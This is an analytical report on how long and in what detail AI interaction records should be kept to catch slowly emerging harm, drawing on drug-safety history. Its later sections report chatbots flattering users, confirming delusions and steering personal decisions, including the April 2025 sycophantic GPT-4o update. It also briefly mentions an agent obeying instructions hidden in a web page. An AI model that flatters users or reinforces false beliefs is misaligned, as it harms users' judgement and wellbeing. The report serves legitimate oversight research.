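# Which AI interaction records to keep, in what detail and for how long, to detect slowly emerging misbehaviour

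## The problem of slow misbehaviour, and what drug safety offers

An update might make an AI model slightly worse at one kind of advice, such as how far apart to take doses of a common painkiller, so that it gives a faulty answer in one conversation in ten thousand. A reviewer who read one of these conversations would probably take the error for an ordinary slip and let it pass. At ten million conversations a day, the model would give the bad advice a thousand times daily, but no one could see the pattern without comparing many of those conversations.

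Harm of this sort is diffuse. It consists of many incidents that each look minor or accidental, and it becomes visible only in aggregate. The detection lag is the time between a behaviour's first occurrence and its discovery. When the lag runs to months, investigators depend on the records stored at the time. An interaction record is everything stored about one exchange with an AI system, including the text, the settings and the model version. Its core is the transcript, the full text of a conversation or an agent run, including tool calls and their results. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser. Records differ in granularity, which is how detailed they are, and in retention period, which is how long a company keeps them. A company that keeps only daily counts, or deletes its transcripts after a month, limits which questions investigators can answer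 a year later.

Current reporting rules mostly cover identifiable events. The EU AI Act requires companies to report a "serious incident", such as a death or serious damage to property, within fifteen days at most. A thousand slightly poor answers may never be recorded as such an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists how to count incidents as an unsolved question when one model's harm is spread over many people or many separate deployments.

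### Three situations that get confused

A single serious act can come to light late. For example, an agent might copy a customer's password file in March, and the customer might not find out until September. Investigators then need the complete record of that one run to still exist, rather than statistics across many runs. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on security reporting for agents, points out that an attacker's planted text may be in the agent's input only before or during the run. A company that starts collecting evidence after the discovery may therefore find that the decisive part is gone.

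A low constant rate of harm is a different problem. If the model had given the bad painkiller advice since its release, its records would show no change over time. Detecting the harm would then require many records and an outside standard for good advice. Because the rate is constant, last month's conversations would work as well as last year's, unless the product had so few users that a month of conversations was too small a sample. Older records would become useful after detection, for finding the people who received the advice.

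The age of the records matters a great deal for harm that changes with time. If the rate of harm is growing, investigators need early records as detailed as the recent ones. Without last winter's transcripts, they cannot tell whether this summer's fault is new. If the harm accumulates in one person, the rate per conversation may not change, so investigators need to be able to link that person's conversations. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, count emotional dependency on a chatbot and the loss of skills as harms of this kind. They argue that tests which check content before release cannot detect such harm even in principle, because it builds up over months of use. That seems right for tests that score one answer at a time. A simulation running over many sessions might do better, and automated simulation is one tier of the evaluation scheme they propose.

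### Who can record what

Different organisations also hold different parts of the evidence. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) sorts this evidence into three kinds: how businesses build a model into their products, how people use those products, and what effects follow. Sometimes one company holds most of the first two kinds, as OpenAI does for ChatGPT, which it develops, hosts and sells itself. But often an AI provider runs the model and a business customer runs the application built on it.

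The provider sees the most. Its servers handle every customer's prompts and outputs, and it knows the total volume of use and which version of the model produced each answer. But customers expect confidentiality, and some have zero data retention agreements, under which the provider does not store their prompts and outputs after answering. When people run a freely downloadable model on their own machines, its developer may see nothing.

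A business customer sees only its own conversations. If it has 50,000 a month and one in 10,000 contains a fault, it would have about five bad cases a month to find. But it also has evidence of what happened afterwards, in refunds, complaints, corrected documents and case notes. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital system collecting clinicians' comments on an AI scribe, a program that writes up medical appointments, together with their edits to its text. Enough of these could show that the scribe tends to go wrong when a patient must take medication on a schedule, which the company that built it might never learn from its own logs.

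A third party affected by an AI system may never have used it. A rejected loan applicant, for example, has a letter and a date, and may not know that an algorithm was involved. Yet Sidhu and colleagues argue that reports from affected people are the only way to discover some diffuse incidents that neither the provider nor the business customer can detect. They cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of production incidents. Those incidents were faults in running services, so the figure is only loosely relevant to slow harm to people.

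Reports are also limited because somebody has to notice the problem first. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that caused GPT-4o to flatter users and endorse their delusions, and withdrew it about a week later after complaints spread on social media. Dai and colleagues observe that people shared examples because the fault was widespread, easy to demonstrate and often funny. Someone who gets slightly worse advice about painkillers is unlikely to notice a fault or have an example to share.

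### The layers of a record

A record is like a stack in which each layer holds more detail, and usually more private information, than the one above it.

| Layer | Contents | Question it can help answer |
|---|---|---|
| Usage counts | Conversations per day, by product, region or customer | How many people met the product? |
| Metadata | Time, user and session codes, model version, settings | Do the bad cases share a version or a user? |
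| Derived data | Scores, labels or summaries computed from transcripts | How often did a known problem occur? |
| Transcript | Prompts, answers, tool calls and results | What happened, including things nobody was looking for? |
| Transcript with reasoning trace and technical context | The above plus intermediate text, the operator's standing instructions and logs of surrounding software | Why did it happen, and can anyone reproduce it? |

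The metadata should identify the model snapshot (one fixed version of the model's weights) so that an investigator can trace an output to it. A product name is not enough if the company changes the weights behind it.

Keeping only derived data, such as scores or labels, saves space and reveals less than keeping whole conversations, but someone has to choose in advance what to measure. A "medical question" label would count the painkiller conversations correctly but would not record dose intervals. Retrospective search, which means going back through stored transcripts for a behaviour that nobody was looking for at the time, needs the text. Some derived data is more open-ended. Anthropic's Clio groups similar conversations and has a model label the groups afterwards, so it can reveal unexpected kinds of use. It is much less clear whether a subtle error inside an ordinary topic would form its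 own group.

A reasoning trace is the text a model writes before it acts or answers. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers store it along with the inputs and outputs of every component, because the trace can help distinguish causes that look identical from outside. For example, an agent that leaked a file may have missed a warning or followed an instruction hidden in a web page. The paper also concedes that a trace does not always reflect the computation that produced the answer, so it gives investigators only a lead.

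### How drug safety monitoring works

Medicine has dealt with rare and late harms for decades. Pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for harm after they go on sale, is needed because clinical trials can miss such harms. The European Medicines Agency's overview, *Pharmacovigilance*, explains that at approval only a relatively small number of carefully selected patients have taken a medicine, for a limited time and under close supervision. Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, put the usual maximum at about 3,000 participants. If a side effect affects one patient in ten thousand, a trial of that size has roughly a 74% chance of including no cases. Short trials also miss late effects, however many patients they enrol. Duijnhoven, Straus and colleagues (2013), in *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines*,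 examined medicines that the European agency approved between 2000 and 2010 and judged that too few patients had been studied to assess the long-term safety of medicines for chronic use.

So regulators keep watching, starting with voluntary reports. A doctor or patient who suspects a side effect sends in a report that describes the reaction, gives the medicine's name, dose, batch number and dates, and lists any other drugs involved. Manufacturers report too, often because the law requires it. The World Health Organization's global collection of these reports dates from 1968 and held more than 40 million by the end of 2024, according to *VigiBase*, a profile of the database.

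Those millions are a small fraction of the side effects that occur. *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms* summarises a review by Hazell and Shakir of 37 studies from 12 countries that compared known side effects with reported ones. The median share that went unreported was 94%. Severe reactions can also go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian count of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, over six years. The national monitoring programme had received reports of only 4% of them.

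When similar reports accumulate, analysts may declare a signal, meaning information that suggests a possible new link between a product and a harm and is strong enough to justify investigation. *What is a signal?*, from the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, stresses that a signal is essentially a hypothesis and usually rests on more than one report. To estimate how often the harm occurs, analysts also need to know how many people took the medicine, known as exposure. Fifty reports from ten thousand patients would suggest a much higher rate than fifty from ten million. The FDA, the US regulator, warns that its report database cannot show how often a side effect occurs, partly because publicity and a drug's time on the market influence how many people report.

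Researchers can fill part of the gap with follow-up studies, which use health records or prescription databases to compare patients who received the medicine with similar patients who did not, over longer periods and in far larger groups than a trial could include. For an individual patient, a doctor can stop the drug to see whether the reaction fades and, where it is safe, give it again to see whether the reaction returns. If the evidence supports the link, the regulator may change the label or take the drug off the market.

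### Carrying the method over to AI

Balendran and colleagues, in *npj Digital Medicine*, proposed doing the same for AI. They call it algorithmovigilance, a term from a 2021 article by Embi about algorithms in healthcare. They want evaluation to continue after approval, case reports open to patients and staff as well as developers, a shared vocabulary so that reports from different hospitals match, tests of cause, and published lists of known harms. To test cause, where a doctor would stop and restart a drug, an investigator would rerun the AI system under the conditions of the error and then remove components one at a time. They also say that automatic logs list each step of a system's execution but may leave out the clinical setting, which makes errors hard to reproduce. Their subject is medicine, though they say the ideas apply beyond it.

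Other researchers also draw on drug safety. Dai and colleagues take the US vaccine reporting system as one of their templates, and Williams and Scurrell call drug surveillance the closest analogue to tracking harms that depend on a user's stage of life. All of this is argument from precedent, which is weaker support than a trial of the method on an AI product. Even in healthcare, where the precedent is closest, only 9% of AI tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release, according to a review cited in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025).

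The analogy could fail in at least three places, though not all of them count against it. The most familiar is that AI products change often. A tablet has a stable composition, whereas a company can alter a model, its instructions or its tools at any time. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026) warns against stretching the comparison for this reason. Frequent change splits the exposure data into many short periods, each with fewer conversations in which to spot a fault. But it also creates experiments that drug regulators rarely get, such as the withdrawal of the GPT-4o update, which was in effect like stopping a drug for everyone at once.

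Secondly, AI use can be recorded in full. Drug regulators don't see patients take each dose, but a provider's servers handle every exchange, so in principle the provider can count bad answers and total answers without relying on the few people who report problems. The obstacle is privacy, because drug safety studies mostly use de-identified data and conversations are hard to de-identify. Sidhu and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can recover sensitive information even after companies replace names with codes or aggregate the data.

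The third difference, and the only one that full recording does not solve, is that AI harm often happens outside the record, after the user has closed the window. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) describes monitoring that extends to health outcomes as a long-term ideal, and names data silos between organisations as an obstacle. Someone who follows the bad painkiller advice and damages their liver will go to a hospital, which will record the drug and probably the dose. The provider has a transcript in which the answer looks plausible, and nothing links it to the hospital's record.

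## How delayed drug harms were discovered, and from which records

The medicines diethylstilbestrol, rofecoxib and benfluorex each harmed people for years before regulators or the manufacturer acted. For diethylstilbestrol, the evidence came from mothers' memories; for rofecoxib, from a trial and a health organisation's prescription files; and for benfluorex, from family doctors' notes and a national insurer's database.

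### Diethylstilbestrol: a cancer in the next generation

Diethylstilbestrol (DES) is a synthetic oestrogen that doctors gave to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. The FDA approved that use in 1947, and UChicago Medicine's *The DES saga* (2018) reports that about 4.8 million American women took it during pregnancy over 25 years. A randomised trial published in 1953 found that it did not prevent miscarriage. The drug's worst effect appeared years later, in the daughters of women who took it. The trial could not have revealed this, because its participants' daughters were still small children.

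That effect was clear-cell adenocarcinoma, a rare cancer of the vagina and cervix. In 1966 doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston began to find it in patients aged 15 to 22. The hospital had never recorded vaginal cancer in a woman under 50, so a handful of cases was enough to worry the doctors. During the interviews that followed, one mother mentioned a drug she had taken while pregnant and wondered whether it was related to her daughter's illness.

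Herbst, Ulfelder and Poskanzer tested the idea with a case-control study in *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina* (1971). This method compares people who already have a disease (the cases) with similar people who don't (the controls), to see whether the cases were more likely to have been exposed to the suspected cause. For each of eight patients, the researchers found four other young women born in the same hospital within five days of the patient. They interviewed the mothers of all 40 women about bleeding, earlier miscarriages, smoking, X-rays and the drugs they had taken.

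Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES. None of the 32 control mothers had, according to the paper's abstract, but UChicago Medicine reports that one had. The discrepancy hardly matters, because either result would be very unlikely if DES had nothing to do with the cancer. Ignoring the matching of controls to patients, a split of seven to none would then occur by chance about once in 2.3 million times, and seven to one about once in 300,000.

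Working backwards from the cases took far less effort than following exposed daughters from birth would have. *A complete durable response of vaginal clear cell carcinoma with pembrolizumab* quotes an estimate that about one exposed daughter in 750 developed the cancer. At that rate, a study that enrolled a thousand of them at birth and followed them for twenty years could be expected to find one or two cases. Herbst and colleagues gave the example of another Boston hospital, which had treated 675 patients with DES and had a single case in its records.

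But a case-control study needs exposure histories for healthy people as well as sick ones, going back to the time of the suspected cause, which here was about two decades earlier. The histories also have to be equally good in both groups. A mother whose daughter has cancer may search her memory harder than one whose daughter is well, which would exaggerate the link. The reason for the prescription matters too. Bleeding and earlier miscarriages were also more common among the patients' mothers, which raised the possibility that troubled pregnancies, rather than the drug, had caused the cancer. Herbst and colleagues pointed out that doctors prescribed DES for these problems, which plausibly explained why they were more common, but eight cases were too few to settle the question.

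The discovery therefore depended on knowing who had been born where and when, and on what women remembered. Their recall was good, probably because few people forget a medicine they took to save a pregnancy, but it was incomplete. By 1972 the researchers had gathered 91 cases and obtained pregnancy histories from 66 of the mothers. Of these, 49 had taken DES or a related drug, and nine had been treated for bleeding or an earlier pregnancy loss with something nobody could still identify.

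Fifty years later, *Risk of clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina and cervix among US women* (White, Weir and colleagues, 2022) used birth year as a stand-in for exposure, comparing women born from 1947 through 1971 with women born earlier. With only that comparison, Herbst and colleagues might have noticed a new cancer among women born after the war, but everything else that changed for pregnant women in those years would also have been a possible cause.

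### Rofecoxib: a common illness that hid the cause

Merck sold the painkiller rofecoxib as Vioxx from May 1999 to September 2004, largely for arthritis. The drug raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, which are common in older people anyway, so a doctor whose patient had a heart attack would have had little reason to blame it or file a report. Voluntary reports, and the statistical screening analysts apply to them, are much better suited to detecting harms that are otherwise rare, such as an unusual cancer.

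An early warning came in 2000, when patients on rofecoxib in the VIGOR trial had more heart attacks than patients on naproxen, an older painkiller. But nobody in the trial took a placebo, so the result could also have meant that naproxen protected the heart. Sales ended because of another trial, APPROVe, which tested whether rofecoxib could stop polyps from coming back in the large bowel. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005), in *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib in a colorectal adenoma chemoprevention trial*, reported that 46 patients on the drug and 26 on placebo had a confirmed heart attack, stroke or similar event. The rates were 1.50 and 0.78 per 100 patient-years (a patient-year is one patient followed for one year), and the relative risk (the first rate divided by the second) was 1.92.

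The paper also stated that the two groups had similar event rates for the first 18 months, which implied that short courses were safe. In June 2006 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a correction that removed this statement. The researchers had tested whether the relative risk changed over time, and HealthDay reported that they had measured time on an ordinary scale although their stated method called for a logarithmic one, which spreads out the early months. The journal's statistical consultant, quoted in Physician's First Watch (2006), said the data could not show that a shorter course was safe, but Merck stood by the 18-month figure.

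A second problem was that staff followed patients for harm only during treatment and for 14 days afterwards. If someone stopped taking the tablets in month three and had a heart attack in month five, the first analysis did not count it. When the investigators added later events, the two groups seemed to diverge from about the fourth month, according to HealthDay, but there were too few events for the difference to be statistically significant.

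Baron, Sandler and colleagues (2008), in *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib*, obtained longer follow-up on 84% of the 2,587 participants. They counted 59 events in the rofecoxib group and 34 in the placebo group, and the relative risk changed little over time. This fits a risk that rises early and persists for a year after the last dose. The 18-month threshold therefore resulted at least partly from the recording rule, and the investigators could correct it only because they could still trace most of the patients.

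In *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (2005), Graham, Campen and colleagues studied ordinary patients using the records of Kaiser Permanente, a health organisation that held computer files on prescriptions, hospital admissions and deaths for more than six million members in California. In a cohort of 1,394,764 people prescribed rofecoxib or a related painkiller between 1999 and 2001, they found 8,143 cases of heart attack or sudden cardiac death and matched each with up to four controls.

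This is called a nested case-control study because the cases and controls all came from one defined cohort. Pharmacies had logged the prescriptions before anyone fell ill, so faulty memory could not distort the comparison. Such a study produces an odds ratio, which is the odds that a case had taken the drug divided by the odds that a control had. For a rare disease, this ratio is close to the relative risk. Rofecoxib's odds ratio compared with celecoxib, a similar painkiller, was 1.59 overall and 3.58 at doses above 25 milligrams a day.

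Only 26,748 of the cohort's 1.4 million members had received rofecoxib. The high-dose figure rests on ten cases and eight controls, which is why its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.27 to 10.11. Tablet strength was also an unreliable guide to dose, because some patients with 25-milligram tablets were taking two a day and others were halving 50-milligram tablets. A panel that did not know who had fallen ill had to work out the real doses from the prescription histories. The data did not include smoking or low-dose aspirin use, so the researchers telephoned a sample of controls to check that these did not differ much between users of the different drugs.

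Records like these could probably have exposed the problem sooner. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) used British family doctors' notes to estimate how many years of sales it would have taken to detect the link between rofecoxib and cardiovascular events. A nested case-control study would have found it after three years, and a case-crossover study after two. The case-crossover design uses only people who fell ill, and compares their use of the drug in the three months before the event with their use in earlier three-month windows. The paper also cites a Danish study that needed only 1.5 years with another design built around the cases. The United States has since set up the Sentinel network, a standing system for questions of this kind.

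There are two reasons to doubt the two-year figure. The researchers knew which drug and which harm to look for, although after VIGOR a safety team in 2001 would have known that too. More seriously, the case-crossover method overstates the risk while a drug's use is growing, as Moslemzadeh and colleagues acknowledge, because people are then more likely to be taking it in any later window. Their estimate was a nearly fourfold risk after two years but only 1.83 over the whole period, so growing use after the launch may explain some of the early signal.

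The British notes also had less complete information on dose. Where a daily dose was missing, the researchers assumed that the patient took the drug only as needed and entered a low value. They found almost the same risk at high and low doses, whereas the Kaiser study had found a large difference. The missing information could have obscured a real effect of dose in the British data.

### Benfluorex: thirty-three years on sale

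French doctors prescribed benfluorex, sold as Mediator, from 1976 until November 2009, mainly to overweight people with diabetes. About 300,000 patients a year were taking it in France. Two chemically related drugs, fenfluramine and dexfenfluramine, had left the market in 1997 after doctors linked them to damaged heart valves, which gave reason to suspect benfluorex during its last twelve years on sale. But the medical literature contained only two case reports of valve disease in benfluorex patients when Irène Frachon and her colleagues at the university hospital in Brest described six patients of their own. Five had high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs, and one had severe valve disease.

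Frachon, Etienne and colleagues (2010), in *Benfluorex and Unexplained Valvular Heart Disease*, then searched the hospital's discharge records for everyone admitted with a leaking mitral valve between 2003 and mid-2009. Of 682 patients, 636 had a known cause, such as rheumatic heart disease. The 27 without one became the cases, and the researchers matched each with two controls from the explained group. Nineteen of the 27 cases had taken benfluorex, against three of the 54 controls, so the odds of having taken it were about 40 times as high among the cases. Adjusting for weight, diabetes and use of dexfenfluramine reduced this odds ratio to 17, with a confidence interval from 3.5 to 83. The wide interval left the size of the risk very uncertain, but there was much less doubt that the risk existed.

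The study relied on family doctors' files to establish which drugs patients had taken. Research nurses telephoned the patients and their doctors without knowing which patients were cases, and asked the doctors to look up past prescriptions. Fifteen of the 81 patients had died, yet the nurses obtained a drug history from a family doctor for every one. One 84-year-old woman could not confirm a long course of benfluorex that her doctor reported.

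The files were good enough to separate users from non-users but often lacked doses and dates, so the researchers could not test whether more of the drug did more damage. Without the files, the researchers would have had to rely on patients' memories of a drug that had been on sale since 1976 and, for patients who had died, on what their relatives knew.

France's national health insurer could check the finding on a far larger scale because it could link its prescription reimbursement data to hospital stays. Its researchers first ran a cohort study, which followed about a million people with diabetes and compared users of the drug with non-users. *Benfluorex, valvulopathies cardiaques et décès* (Weill, Païta and colleagues, 2010), which cites that study and three others, puts the risk of valve-replacement surgery after exposure to benfluorex at four times the usual level.

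Their own report, which the French drug regulator had requested, examined deaths in a group of 303,259 people who had received at least one box of benfluorex in 2006. By the end of 2009, hospitals had admitted 556 of them with leaking heart valves, and 58 of those patients had died by July 2010. The 58 deaths cannot be used as a count of the drug's victims, because the report had no comparison group and the probable causes of death included leukaemia and other cancers.

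The researchers had to start from 2006 because, by the time they did the work, the database no longer held individual prescription data from earlier years. By 2006, benfluorex had been on sale for three decades. A patient who took it throughout the 1990s and stopped in 2005 did not show up as exposed, and one who had already taken it for twenty years looked the same as one who began in 2006.

Other researchers combined sales figures with the risk measured in the 2006 data to estimate that the drug had caused roughly 3,100 hospital admissions and 1,300 deaths between 1976 and 2009, according to HealthDay's *Fen-Phen Derivative Likely Caused >1,000 Deaths in France*. Sales totals were enough to estimate the scale of the harm, provided that the risk per user had stayed about the same over the years, but not to identify which former patients needed a heart scan.

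Some of the damage would not have appeared in anyone's records. *Echocardiographic Evidence for Valvular Toxicity of Benfluorex* describes a trial that found valve leaks in 82 patients on benfluorex, compared with 33 on pioglitazone, another diabetes drug. Most of the leaks were of the mildest grade, and none caused symptoms. The investigators found them because they had planned heart scans from the start.

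### How long discovery usually takes

These delays had different causes. The DES cancers took at least 15 years to appear in the first patients, and better monitoring could not have shown them much earlier. Rofecoxib's harm probably began within months and went unrecognised because it looked like ordinary heart disease. Published figures on time to discovery mix the two kinds of delay, and they also use different start and end points.

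*Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) measures three intervals for medicines that regulators or manufacturers had withdrawn over side effects. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) tracks all 222 new medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010. Of these, 71 (32%) had at least one withdrawal, new boxed warning (the most prominent kind on a US label) or official safety communication. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs and also counts lesser additions to the label, which helps explain its shorter interval.

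| Study | Clock starts | Clock stops | Median in years (middle half of cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onakpoya and colleagues, drugs launched after 1960 | Launch | First published report of the reaction | 4 (1–10) |
| Same drugs | First published report | First withdrawal in any country | 3 (0–8) |
| Same drugs | Launch | First withdrawal in any country | 10 (3–19) |
| Downing and colleagues | FDA approval | First withdrawal, boxed warning or safety communication | 4.2 (2.5–6.0) |
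| *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs* | FDA approval | First safety action, including lesser label warnings | 2.2 (1.3–3.8) |

Across all 462 withdrawn medicines, including those from before 1960, the medians were longer, at eight years from launch to first report, six from report to withdrawal, and 18 from launch to withdrawal. (Medians of separate intervals need not add up.) Onakpoya and colleagues credit better monitoring for much of the fall in the time to first report. Some of that fall may be an illusion, because the study could include a drug launched in 2000 only if it was withdrawn by 2014, which leaves out recent drugs whose harms took longer to discover. Drugs with quicker first reports did not leave the market any sooner after those reports.

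The evidence for withdrawal decisions was often thin. In the same study, case reports were the best available evidence for 71% of withdrawals. That share was 85% for drugs launched in the 1950s and 35% for those launched from 2000 on, although the last figure comes from only 26 drugs.

Downing and colleagues included drugs that had no safety event, but their median time to a safety event covers only the drugs that had one. Their median follow-up was about 12 years, too short for a harm like that of DES to appear.

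These intervals show roughly how old the earliest relevant records are when somebody needs them. They are a poorer guide to the detection lag, which starts with the first injury, because none of them starts there and the date of that injury is usually unknown. For the withdrawn drugs launched after 1960, records from the first year of sale were typically ten years old at the first withdrawal, and for a quarter of those drugs they were at least 19 years old.

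### What drug makers must keep

European law allows for delays of this length. Commission Implementing Regulation 520/2012 requires companies to keep safety data and documents on each medicine for as long as it is authorised and for at least ten years afterwards. The US rule, 21 CFR 314.80, requires companies to keep records of all adverse drug experiences known to them for ten years, including raw data and correspondence. It does not tie this period to the end of marketing, so the ten years appear to run from the date of each record.

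The difference is large for a product sold for many years. Suppose a company received a report of a leaking heart valve in 1980 and kept selling the drug until its authorisation ended in 2009. It could destroy the report in 1990 if the ten years ran from the date of the record, but would have to keep it until at least 2019 if they ran from the end of the authorisation. The first rule allows the company to destroy the oldest evidence while people are still taking the drug, and the longer a harm goes unnoticed, the more of its history is lost. The second preserves the early records for comparison, but the company cannot know in advance how long it will have to store them.

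Both rules mainly protect reports of suspected harm, which would not have been enough in any of the three cases. The cancer linked to DES appeared in the daughters of women who had taken it, so for decades there was nothing to report. The researchers also needed to know what healthy people had taken. They learned this from mothers' memories, Kaiser's prescription files, family doctors' notes and the French insurer's database, and neither rule requires anyone to keep such sources. In August 2010, when the French regulator asked the insurer about benfluorex deaths, the individual prescription data went back less than five years.

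## Harm that builds up over many conversations

In all three drug cases, researchers could match evidence of who had taken the medicine with evidence of who had fallen ill. The main studies of gradual harm from chatbots have had only the first kind of evidence, in the form of conversations. They use either a very large random sample of single conversations or the long chat histories of a few people who say they were harmed.

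### A million and a half single conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied a random sample of 1,499,397 conversations from one week of consumer use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in December 2025. They looked at how often people risked losing their independent judgement in any of three ways. In reality distortion, the user may come away with false beliefs, for example because Claude agrees that a neighbour is spying on them. In value judgement distortion, the user lets Claude decide what is right or wrong. In action distortion, the user lets Claude make a personal decision, such as whether to end a relationship and what to say.

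The researchers used two AI models to screen and rate the sampled conversations, without reading any themselves. The smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded those that were plainly irrelevant, such as requests for help with code, which left 110,233. The larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each one from "none" to "severe" on every form of distortion. On 50 other conversations, Opus's ratings matched a person's exactly 74% of the time and were within one step 96% of the time. In a separate test, Haiku wrongly discarded about 12% of the conversations that Opus rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

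Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

| Form of distortion | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with a hundred million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion. The risk was concentrated in personal matters, with about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle rated moderate or severe, compared with less than 1% of those on software. Ratings also tended to be worse when the user was vulnerable, and about one conversation in 300 involved someone in severe distress or crisis.

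These rates measure potential harm. A severe rating means the conversation was the kind that could mislead someone, but the study usually could not establish whether it had.

The ratings also depend on how much of a pattern falls within one conversation. Under the researchers' instructions to the model, a single request for a moral verdict might count as mild, while asking "Do you think I'm a good person?" more than forty times in the same conversation would count as severe. Someone who asked Claude the same question once a day for forty days would therefore appear as forty mild cases at most. For privacy reasons, the study did not link a user's conversations, so it could not distinguish this person from forty people who had each asked once.

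There was some evidence of build-up within conversations. In most groups of conversations that the model flagged for reality distortion, the user's claims became more elaborate as Claude kept confirming them. Value judgement distortion was usually steadier, with the user repeatedly asking for verdicts on the same situation.

Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time. Outside researchers have the same difficulty. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes a pilot programme in which teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each received grouped results from a separate random sample of about 250,000 conversations. The programme did not support following the same people from month to month. The appendix also warns that a model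 told to name a problem in every conversation will find one, however small. Sharma and colleagues avoided this by including "none" on their scale.

### Did the rate rise?

The study also reports that potentially harmful conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude conversations for only a limited period, so for this finding the researchers used conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, which the company keeps for longer. They classified 563,612 of these, about 43,000 for each full month from October 2024.

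All three forms of distortion increased, most sharply from around June 2025. By November, about 5% of the rated conversations showed mild reality distortion and about 4% involved a moderately vulnerable user. The rates also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards personal subjects cannot explain the whole increase.

A change in who rates conversations might explain more of the increase. As models improve, fewer people have broken code to complain about, so personal conversations could make up a larger share of those rated. The proportion of thumbs-up ratings rose from 76% in October 2024 to 84% a year later. That shift alone would have increased flagged conversations' share of the total by only about a tenth, even if every one of them had received a thumbs up. The kind of satisfied user who leaves a rating may also have changed, but we can't check this from the ratings.

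The rise roughly coincides with the release of two new models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Sharma and colleagues doubt that these were the whole cause, because the rise took several months, whereas a new model should have produced a sudden jump. A modest random sample of ordinary conversations from each month would have shown whether the rise only reflected a change in who clicks to give feedback, although Claude's users as a whole could still have changed.

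### Nineteen people's chat histories

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) covers far fewer people in much more depth. It analyzes 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 users who had reported psychological harm, some through relatives. The researchers recruited participants through a survey, press coverage, word of mouth and the Human Line Project, a support group for people emotionally harmed by chatbots.

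Some changes are visible only across many conversations. One participant started using a chatbot to write fiction and came to believe that it was a sentient version of one of the characters. Another asked for a ritual message that would preserve the chatbot's personality, then pasted it into one conversation after another and kept revising it, until the chatbot told them that they had built a "symbolic consciousness scaffolding". A reviewer who saw only the early fiction, or only one copy of the pasted message, would have had little reason to worry.

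Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, and together these contained less than a tenth of all the messages. Someone who picked one of these users' conversations at random would therefore often get a short one and miss the very long ones. After a message from either side expressing romantic interest, conversations continued for more than twice as long, on average, as after other messages. Such talk may have kept people engaged, or people who were already engaged may have talked this way.

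The statistics make limited use of the long histories because another AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, labelled each message after seeing only the three before it. The accounts of how people changed therefore come mainly from the researchers' own reading. The labels were also unreliable for some purposes. The researchers confirmed only 82 of the 133 messages that the model flagged as expressing violent thoughts. For nine of the 19 participants, they could not work out which model the person had been talking to, so those cases cannot be traced to a particular release.

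The bigger weakness is the lack of a comparison group. Herbst and colleagues could implicate DES because they had also interviewed the mothers of healthy young women. Moore and colleagues had no logs from heavy users who came to no harm, and they left out logs that showed no sign of delusions. They found sycophancy, meaning flattery and excessive agreement, in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages, but the figure might be just as high for users who were not harmed. They say their labels describe these 19 people and cannot be used to tell delusional conversations from others.

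Recruiting people who report harm also leaves out everyone who has not noticed any. Sharma and colleagues found that most users who had acted on a false belief confirmed by Claude still held that belief, and such people would be unlikely to volunteer for a study of chatbot harm. The 19 histories are therefore good evidence that a spiral can run through hundreds of conversations over several months, but we can't estimate from them how often this happens.

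### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Most of the conversations in those histories were with GPT-4o, which is also the model in the best-documented case of a company releasing a harmful change in behaviour after its own tests looked good.

In March 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other company leaders received many puzzling emails from people who described incredible conversations with ChatGPT and felt it understood them as no person ever had. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, describes these emails as one of the first signs of trouble.

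At about this time, OpenAI was testing several candidates for an update to GPT-4o in A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare the results. Users came back to one version more often than the others. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried that version, found it sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but management released it anyway, according to The Decoder's summary of the same investigation.

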